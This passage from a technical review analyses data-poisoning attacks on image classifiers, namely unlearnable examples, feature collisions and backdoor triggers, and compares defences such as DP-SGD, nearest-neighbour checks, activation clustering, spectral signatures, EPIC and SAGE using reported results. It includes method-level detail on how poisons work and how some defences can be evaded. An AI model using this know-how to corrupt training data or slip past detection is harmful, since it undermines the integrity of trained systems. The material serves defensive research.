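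But there is no conflict within the training data. Every dog image has the cat features and is labelled "dog", so a victim model can fit the poisons almost perfectly (99.99% for ResNet-18). Flipped labels lower accuracy by outnumbering correct ones, and here there are no correct ones to outnumber. The perturbations are also separable by label, like the others that Yu and colleagues tested.

The collision is thus between the training set and the clean test images. It still counts as a feature collision by Hong and colleagues' definition, because the network learns the opposite of what clean data would have taught it about these features. As with error-minimising noise, the network learns an added pattern that predicts the label. The main difference is that Huang and colleagues add a pattern that indicates no class in a clean image, while Fowl and colleagues add one that normally indicates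 another class.

### What the networks still learn

If the patterns keep a network from learning anything else, a poisoned network should contain no useful features. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by freezing all the layers of poisoned networks except the last, which they retrained on 5,000 clean images. They did this for the network saved after each epoch and reported the best result.

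They also tried to remove the patterns from the data. A linear classifier trained on the poisoned images has one list of pixel weights per class, which gives ten directions for CIFAR-10. Removing each image's component along these directions should remove any pattern that a linear model can learn from the images. They then trained new networks on what was left. These are their accuracies on clean test images, in percent:

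| Perturbation | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Patterns removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, per image | 24.6 | 39.6 | 65.2 |
| Error-minimising, per class | 14.5 | 34.1 | 90.0 |
| Synthetic separable noise | 25.8 | 43.3 | 88.0 |
| Random, per class | 10.0 | 66.8 | 90.4 |
| Adversarial poisons | 8.0 | 70.0 | 14.7 |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.8 | 58.7 | 13.0 |

A network with random weights reached 36.0% accuracy when only its last layer was trained, so accuracy well above that indicates features learned from the photographs. Networks trained on adversarial poisons learned many such features, while those trained on error-minimising noise learned almost none. Networks trained on random or autoregressive noise learned useful features in the first few epochs, but further training on the noise destroyed them.

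The difference between adversarial poisons and error-minimising noise supports the distinction drawn above. A network trained on adversarial poisons learns real features but attaches them to the wrong labels, so training a new last layer corrects much of the damage. A new last layer helps less after training on error-minimising noise, because the network has learned few real features.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that poisoning may not keep private information out of a network. They are right about what the networks contain, but retraining the last layer isn't a practical way around the protection. It needs 5,000 clean images, and Fowl and colleagues got 82.3% accuracy by training a network from scratch on 5,000 clean images alone.

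The last column is the best evidence for insertion. Where all the images in a class share a pattern, removing ten directions out of 3,072 restored nearly all the accuracy, so the patterns must have caused the loss. The method failed on adversarial poisons, even though a linear model can classify those perturbations on their own. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues explain that their linear model trained on whole images, where the perturbations are harder to find.

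Autoregressive noise, in which each pixel depends on its neighbours according to a class-specific rule, is the exception to Yu and colleagues' account. A linear model could fit only 39.6% of these perturbations, compared with 53.9% of clean images, yet the noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.8%. Linear separability is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the attack to work. A small two-layer convolutional network can still classify the noise, so the shortcut explanation still holds if "easy to learn" means easy for the victim's kind of network.

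### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) also considers linear shortcuts an incomplete explanation and proposes one based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It reports that adversarial and autoregressive poisons are about as hard to separate as clean data. This seems to contradict the 91.5–100% that Yu and colleagues reported for adversarial poisons. The two results may describe different things, since perturbations that are separable on their own may not be separable once they are added to photographs.

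The paper's other objection, that linear shortcuts can't explain why accuracy falls as low as 10%, is less convincing. The shortcut account predicts accuracy near chance, because a network that relies entirely on a pattern has no basis for classifying inputs without it.

Liu and colleagues extend the linear account by training a linear classifier on clean images and using it to design perturbations that predict the label while making the rest of the image uninformative to that classifier. This takes about 40 seconds for CIFAR-10 and reduces the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 92.1% to 12.8%. They propose that unlearnable examples work by making a deep network behave more like a linear one, which can't learn complex features.

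They measure linearity by how much accuracy falls when an attacker shifts every pixel of a test image by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. More linear networks tend to be more vulnerable to this. With half the training images poisoned and a shift of 1 on a scale of 255, accuracy fell by 44 points, compared with 28 for a network trained on clean images alone. All eight methods they tested, including autoregressive noise, increased the vulnerability. However, the measure is indirect, because a network that has learned to rely on faint patterns would probably be sensitive to faint changes whether or not it had become more linear.

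Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, look at the weights instead, measuring the largest change in training loss that a small change to each layer's weights can cause. For most methods, this change in loss was smaller than in clean training, which fits the idea that the network stops learning once the patterns have reduced its error to nearly zero. Adversarial poisons were the exception, and Ye and colleagues regard them as conventional poisoning rather than true unlearnability.

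They also found that unlearnable images remained useful for training networks on several tasks at once, such as segmentation and depth estimation. An inserted pattern predicts only the labels the poisoner designed it for, so photographs that an owner has made useless for learning to recognise objects may still be useful for other tasks.

Even for a single task, the effect may not last. In *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on keeping knowledge out of models, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this protection "shallow" because small changes to a poisoned network's weights can recover much of the hidden knowledge.

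### When part of the training set stays clean

The attack mostly disappears if even a small part of the training set is clean. Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different shares of poisoned images, chosen at random from all classes. These are the accuracies in percent. The first three rows come from their comparison with other attacks on the full dataset:

| Share poisoned | Perturbation | With poisons | Clean part alone |
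|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Error-minimising | 19.9 | – |
| 100% | Adversarial | 6.3 | – |
| 100% | Synthetic | 13.5 | – |
| 90% | Error-minimising | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| 90% | Adversarial | 85.3 | 82.6 |
| 90% | Synthetic | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| 50% | Error-minimising | 92.8 | 92.4 |
| 50% | Adversarial | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| 50% | Synthetic | 92.9 | 92.4 |

This fails as an attack on the model but works fairly well as protection, because the victim gains little from the poisoned images. In a similar test by Liu and colleagues, adding 45,000 poisoned images to a clean set helped less than adding 5,000 clean ones.

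The two-feature classifier suggests why. A clean coat has no pattern, so the model's error on it stays near 0.5 until the model has learned the garment. If a share $c$ of the images is clean, this takes about $840/(\eta c)$ steps. With 20% clean images, that is five times as many steps as on clean data alone, but the model sees the same number of clean images, so the poisons neither help nor hinder it in learning the garment.

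Liu and colleagues derive the same result for networks. If the average gradients of the clean and the poisoned images are at right angles, a small training step changes the loss on clean images by

$$-\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the poisoned share and $L_c$ the average loss on the clean images. The poisons affect this only by taking up part of each batch. Liu and colleagues assume the right angle and support it with measurements. It is also what the cosine near zero suggested in Hong and colleagues' white-square experiment, so in this respect the poisons behave like a backdoor.

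The results for adversarial poisons are further evidence that they don't work like flipped labels. A network trained on nine mislabelled dogs for every correctly labelled one would learn the wrong label, but a network trained on nine adversarial poisons for every clean image was still 85.3% accurate. It presumably learned to treat cat features differently depending on whether the rest of the image also showed a cat, much as a backdoored network treats a dress differently if it has a white square.

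There may be exceptions. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 91.2% accuracy for a network trained on the clean half of a dataset and 69.7% after adding the unlearnable half. Its method raises the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve on the data, by making the classes overlap. This is closer to collision than to insertion, so it would make sense for these poisons to interfere with clean images.

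### From backdoor to general failure

The damage depends on whether each class still contains clean images, not on how many remain overall. When Yu and colleagues added their synthetic noise to a random 20% of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.0%. When they added it to every image of a single class, only 10% of the dataset, accuracy fell to 2.7% on that class and stayed at 94.7% on the others. Huang and colleagues similarly made networks unable to recognise birds, with little effect on the other classes.

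The same happens with faces. Huang and colleagues poisoned all the training photographs of 50 people in a dataset of 10,575. A network trained on this dataset recognised these people in 16% of clean photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. Someone who wants this protection has to poison all of their photographs, because clean ones already online could be enough to train on.

An inserted pattern can produce either a backdoor or a general failure, depending on how common such patterns are in the training data. In both cases the network gives the pattern a large weight. If the pattern is rare, the network must also learn the ordinary features to fit the clean images, and the result is a backdoor. If every image in every class has a pattern, the network can fit the training data without learning the ordinary features, and it fails whenever the pattern is missing.

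*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* comes closest to a direct comparison. Adding the trigger to some of a class's training images created a backdoor, but adding it to all of them made the network fail on clean images of that class.

A rare pattern doesn't necessarily produce a strong backdoor. Unlearnable examples have correct labels, so if most of a class is clean, the model can learn the class from its natural features without relying on the pattern, as with other clean-label backdoors.

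A network that performs poorly on clean test images can still respond to the inserted patterns as triggers. Liu and colleagues added perturbations from the training images to random clean test images, and the network gave these images the perturbation's label 96.4% of the time. The same network was only 12.8% accurate on clean test images without the perturbations.

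## How each mechanism appears to a defender

The two mechanisms should leave different traces in the training data. In a feature collision, a poison lies among images in feature space that have a different label. In feature insertion, the poisons share a feature that the other images in their class lack, and once the network has learned it, they may form a separate group within that class. Both kinds of poison can also have unusual gradients, at least early in training. Hong and colleagues based their defence on these gradients, hoping it would work against any attack.

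### Clipping gradients and adding noise

They used DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), a training method designed to keep a model from revealing individual training examples. Before each step, it replaces every example's gradient $g$ with

$$\frac{g}{\max(1,\; \|g\|/C)} + \text{noise}$$

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than the clipping norm $C$, and the noise is random. Hong and colleagues ignored the privacy guarantee and looked for settings that stopped attacks with little loss of accuracy.

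In the two-feature classifier, clipping permanently weakens a collision. If the attacker adds four examples with flipped labels for every ten clean ones, the model's probability for the correct class settles at 0.71 without clipping. Clipping with $C = 0.1$ limits each flipped example's gradient to 0.1, so an error of only 0.04 on the clean examples balances the poisons, and the probability rises to 0.96.

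Clipping only delays insertion, because the clean images still don't counteract it. With the same $C$, the model takes about $28/(\eta q)$ steps instead of $2.9/(\eta q)$ to learn to label a coat with a white square as a "dress".

Hong and colleagues' results for random label flips agree with the first calculation. With 40% flips added to the coats and dresses, a clipping norm of 4 reduced the relative accuracy drop from 0.028 to 0.011, and adding noise didn't help further. Against Steinhardt and colleagues' attack, clipping didn't help, and a norm of 2 increased the drop from 0.178 to 0.217. One reason may be that clipping limits each poison's gradient but not the sum of those gradients, and nearly all of these poisons were copies of one image.

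For targeted attacks, Hong and colleagues used feature-space matching against models that had already learned the clean data. The attacker could try up to 100 different poisons per target, one at a time. On Purchase-100, a set of customers' purchase records, clipping reduced the success rate from 46.58% to 9.33%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping reduced the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. When they added noise, the success rate was about the same and the model lost only 15% of its accuracy. Noise alone shouldn't improve accuracy, so they probably loosened the clipping too, as they did on the other datasets.

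An attacker who can use several poisons at once can get around gradient clipping. On the purchase records, such attacks succeeded more than 94% of the time at every clipping norm, although the tightest norm raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.08 to 5.43. Hong and colleagues explain that the clipped gradients still add up. Strong noise keeps the gradients from aligning and reduced the success rate to 7%, but it also cut the model's accuracy by three quarters.

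None of these defence tests includes a backdoor, even though Hong and colleagues had used one to demonstrate insertion. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, later tested DP-SGD against two 4×4-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10. The attack's success rate fell from 70% to 50% for a patch of noise but rose from 80% to 94% for a Firefox logo. Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 69% in both cases.

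### Neighbours with a different label

A more direct way to look for collisions is to compare each image's label with those of its neighbours. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, do this before training on the suspect data:

1. Run every training image through a network and record its features.
2. Find the $k$ images closest to it in feature space.
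3. Discard the image if its own label is not the most common one among them.

A frog image altered to match an airplane's features is still labelled "frog", but most of its neighbours in feature space are airplanes. Other poisons aimed at the same airplane may be nearby and have the same "frog" label. If the defender checks the $k$ nearest neighbours and $k$ is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons can't be a majority.

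Peri and colleagues tested the check on 16 sets of 50 matched poisons, each of which had succeeded against an undefended network. With $k = 5{,}000$, the number of images in a CIFAR-10 class, the check removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and all 16 attacks failed. A simpler filter, which removed the 1% of images farthest from their class average, found only 395 of the poisons. This is expected, because a matched poison has to be close to another class but doesn't have to be unusually far from its own.

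Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons passed the check when they outnumbered the clean images of the target's class. The check also works less well when the target belongs to none of the training classes, because then no cluster of correctly labelled images surrounds the poisons.

The check is unlikely to detect insertion with correct labels, because a bird with a trigger and the label "bird" has other birds as neighbours. If the labels are false, the result probably depends on which network supplies the features. In a network trained only on clean data, as in the test of matched poisons, a stop sign with a trigger and the label "speed limit" would lie among stop signs and fail the check. A network that has learned the trigger may place the same image among speed-limit signs, where it would pass because its label matches theirs.

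### A second group within one class

The way a network learns a trigger can hide it from a neighbour check but can also make it detectable by other methods. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the idea that a poisoned network gives clean images and poisons the same label based on different features. The network labels a clean image as a speed-limit sign based on the features of speed-limit signs, but gives a poison that label based on the features of a stop sign together with the trigger.

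Activation clustering trains a network on the suspect data and collects the last hidden layer's activations for all images with one label. It then reduces the activations to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters. In the usual version, the defender discards the smaller cluster. But the algorithm always produces two clusters, even when the class is clean, so the defender has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the clusters separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

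Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction instead of a cluster. For each label, they find the direction $v$ in feature space along which the images vary most, and give image $x_i$ the score

$$\tau_i = \big((f(x_i) - \bar f)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the image's list of features and $\bar f$ is the average for that label. They discard the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons they expect, and train a new network on the rest.

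This works because poisons with a common cue add variance in one direction. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the images are poisons and their average is a distance $d$ from the clean average, the variance along the line between the two averages grows by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups reliably if

$$d^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

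where $\sigma^2$ is the most that either group varies in any direction. With 5% poisons, the averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart, and with one poison in 5,000 images, about 173. The constant is loose, but the formula shows why a single matched poison is likely to escape.

On CIFAR-10, 250 mislabelled images with a trigger were enough to make a network misclassify about 90% of triggered test images. After filtering and retraining, the misclassification rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's. The triggers included single pixels, so scoring along one direction apparently works in some cases where clustering has trouble. The method failed on raw pixels, where ordinary variation between photographs hid the trigger, so detection depends partly on the network having learned the trigger.

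Even a backdoor may leave no such signature. Saha and colleagues tried the method on their own hidden-trigger poisons. They applied the filter only to the poisoned class and let it flag 135 images, more than the 100 poisons present. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisons, and for one pair it found almost half. They suggest that the poisons were too close to the clean images of their class for the filter to separate them.

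Granziol studies another spectral trace, the curvature of the loss when the pixels of a triggered image change. In his kernel model, the poisons add curvature of

$$\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,\Delta^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the shift in the model's output, $r$ is the distance between the triggered test image and the poisons, and $\ell$ is the distance over which the model treats images as similar. If $r$ is much smaller than $\ell$, the attack keeps its effect but adds almost no curvature. In his experiments with deep networks, attacks also started to succeed with fewer poisons than it took to make the trigger visible in the curvature. Granziol calls such attacks "provably spectrally undetectable", but his proof concerns only this curvature and not the scores of Tran and colleagues.

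### Training on simulated poisons

A defender can also try to make the network insensitive to poisons without finding them. Geiping and colleagues adapt adversarial training to this purpose by attacking their own network in every batch:

1. Split the batch at random into images to poison and images to use as targets.
2. Choose a false label for the targets.
3. Alter the first group so that training on it would push the targets towards the false label.
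4. Train on both groups with their original labels.

Step 3 uses gradient matching, with 5 rounds of changes per batch instead of the 250 an attacker would use. The attackers in the tests knew about the defence and, where possible, prepared their poisons on a network trained in the same way. When three quarters of each batch served as simulated poisons, the success rate of gradient matching fell from 90% to 0%, that of MetaPoison from 70% to 10%, and that of feature-space matching on a frozen extractor from 100% to 15%. The success rate of the hidden-trigger backdoor of Saha and colleagues fell from 56% to 25%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials.

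The defended network assigns poisons near the target to the target's correct class, even though the training data labels them differently. It treats them much like a few mislabelled images. For the frozen extractor, the defence lowered accuracy by about three percentage points and made training take five times as long.

For visible triggers, Geiping and colleagues paste patches onto the images instead. Training with random noise patches reduced the noise trigger's success rate from 70% to 30%, but the Firefox logo's only from 80% to 66%. With patches cut from other photographs, both rates fell to about 26%, and accuracy stayed at 91%. The defence therefore works against different attacks only if the simulated poisons are varied enough to cover them.

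### Removing isolated examples

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang and colleagues look for poisons that are isolated in gradient space rather than clustered. They argue that the poisons that matter most in a targeted attack start from different base images and approach the target's gradient by different routes. After a few epochs, their gradients differ from those of their class and from one another.

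Their method, EPIC, picks a set of central examples in each class, amounting to 10–30% of the data, and assigns every other example to the one with the most similar gradient. It drops any central example that ends up alone, and repeats this every few epochs. Yang and colleagues compared it with other defences against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with networks trained from scratch for 40 epochs:

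| Defence | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 92.5 | 15 |
| Nearest-neighbour check | 21 | 91.9 | 145 |
| Spectral signatures | 17 | 90.1 | 40 |
| Activation clustering | 9 | 84.2 | 31 |
| DP-SGD | 2 | 70.3 | 16 |
| Training on simulated poisons (half of each batch) | 1 | 90.7 | 122 |
| EPIC (10% central examples) | 2.7 | 90.9 | 22 |

EPIC is about as effective as training on simulated poisons and much faster. In longer training runs, it also reduced the success rate of Sleeper Agent, a hidden-trigger backdoor, from 79% to 12%. Yang and colleagues did not test a backdoor with a visible trigger, but they acknowledge that an attacker could evade EPIC by making the effective poisons cluster. Poisons that all contain the same patch might cluster without any extra effort from the attacker.

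### Starting from a few known poisons

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, avoid guessing what trace an attack will leave by assuming that an expert has already identified a few poisons. On CIFAR-10, the defender starts with two known poisons and 20 images known to be clean, two from each class. A network trained on CIFAR-100 supplies the features, and each remaining image gets the score

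$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is its cosine similarity to known image $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches count. The method removes images that score at least 0.5, which means that the two poisons together outweigh the 20 clean images.

Against feature-space matching, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, SAGE removed at least 480 of 500 poisons on average and kept the attack success rate at or below 5%, discarding 769–995 images in total. In the same tests, EPIC's defense against gradient matching discarded about 40% of the training set but only about 60 of the 500 poisons, yet the attack succeeded 5–10% of the time. This fits Yang and colleagues' claim that few of the poisons matter, although losing so much data could itself disrupt an attack.

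Han and colleagues also tested four backdoors with correct labels, using 500 poisons each. Narcissus optimises the trigger, while the three Wicked attacks use existing triggers and choose which images to poison. SPECTRE is a refinement of spectral signatures. The success rates are in percent:

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 4.3 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
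| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 27.2 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 | 93.8 | 56.1 | 46.2 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 | 93.8 | 76.1 | 34.0 |

Activation clustering stopped only one of the four attacks, although it should suit all of them because each inserts a trigger. SAGE weakened all four, but nearly half of the attempts with the blended trigger still succeeded.

SAGE's weak point is that it needs known poisons. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with altered pixels and correct labels, so a defender may have to wait for an attack to succeed before finding any. SAGE also assumes that the unknown poisons resemble the known ones. An attacker could use more varied poisons, and Han and colleagues have not tested SAGE against them.

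### How far the mechanism guides the choice of defence

If the mechanism determined the trace, a neighbour check would be the best filter for matched poisons, and clustering or spectral signatures would be best for triggers. Geiping and colleagues ran all three filters on both kinds of attack and told them exactly how many poisons there were. The success rates, in percent, don't follow this pattern:

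| Filter | Bullseye polytope, frozen extractor | Noise patch | Firefox logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | 80 |
| Nearest-neighbour check | 75 | 73 | 77 |
| Activation clustering | 0 | 80 | 87 |
| Spectral signatures | 0 | 69 | 84 |

The bullseye poisons are designed as collisions, but 500 images from one class gathered around a single target also form a distinct group within that class. The neighbour check may have failed because the poisons' neighbours were so often other poisons. When Han and colleagues tested the same attack with the same pixel limit, a check with $k = 5{,}000$ reduced the success rate to 0%.

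The patches were on 5% of the training images. Geiping and colleagues' description of the attack suggests that these images all came from the attacker's class. If so, they made up half of that class, and a filter that looks for a small unusual group would not have found one. A pattern inserted on every training image would be even harder to filter out, because there would be no clean images for comparison.

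An attack's mechanism is a poor guide to which filter will work. The number of poisons, their labels and the network that supplies the features seem to matter at least as much. A defender who doesn't know the attack also usually can't identify its mechanism before finding the poisons. Still, the existence of both mechanisms is a good reason not to rely on a single filter. Clipping weakens a collision but delays an insertion, and this difference helps to explain why it is not a general defence.

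The attacker's goal makes a more practical difference. Geiping and colleagues point out that a defender can notice an indiscriminate attack from the lost accuracy and adjust the training until accuracy recovers. Targeted and backdoor attacks lack this warning sign, so the defence has to be in place before anyone knows it is needed.
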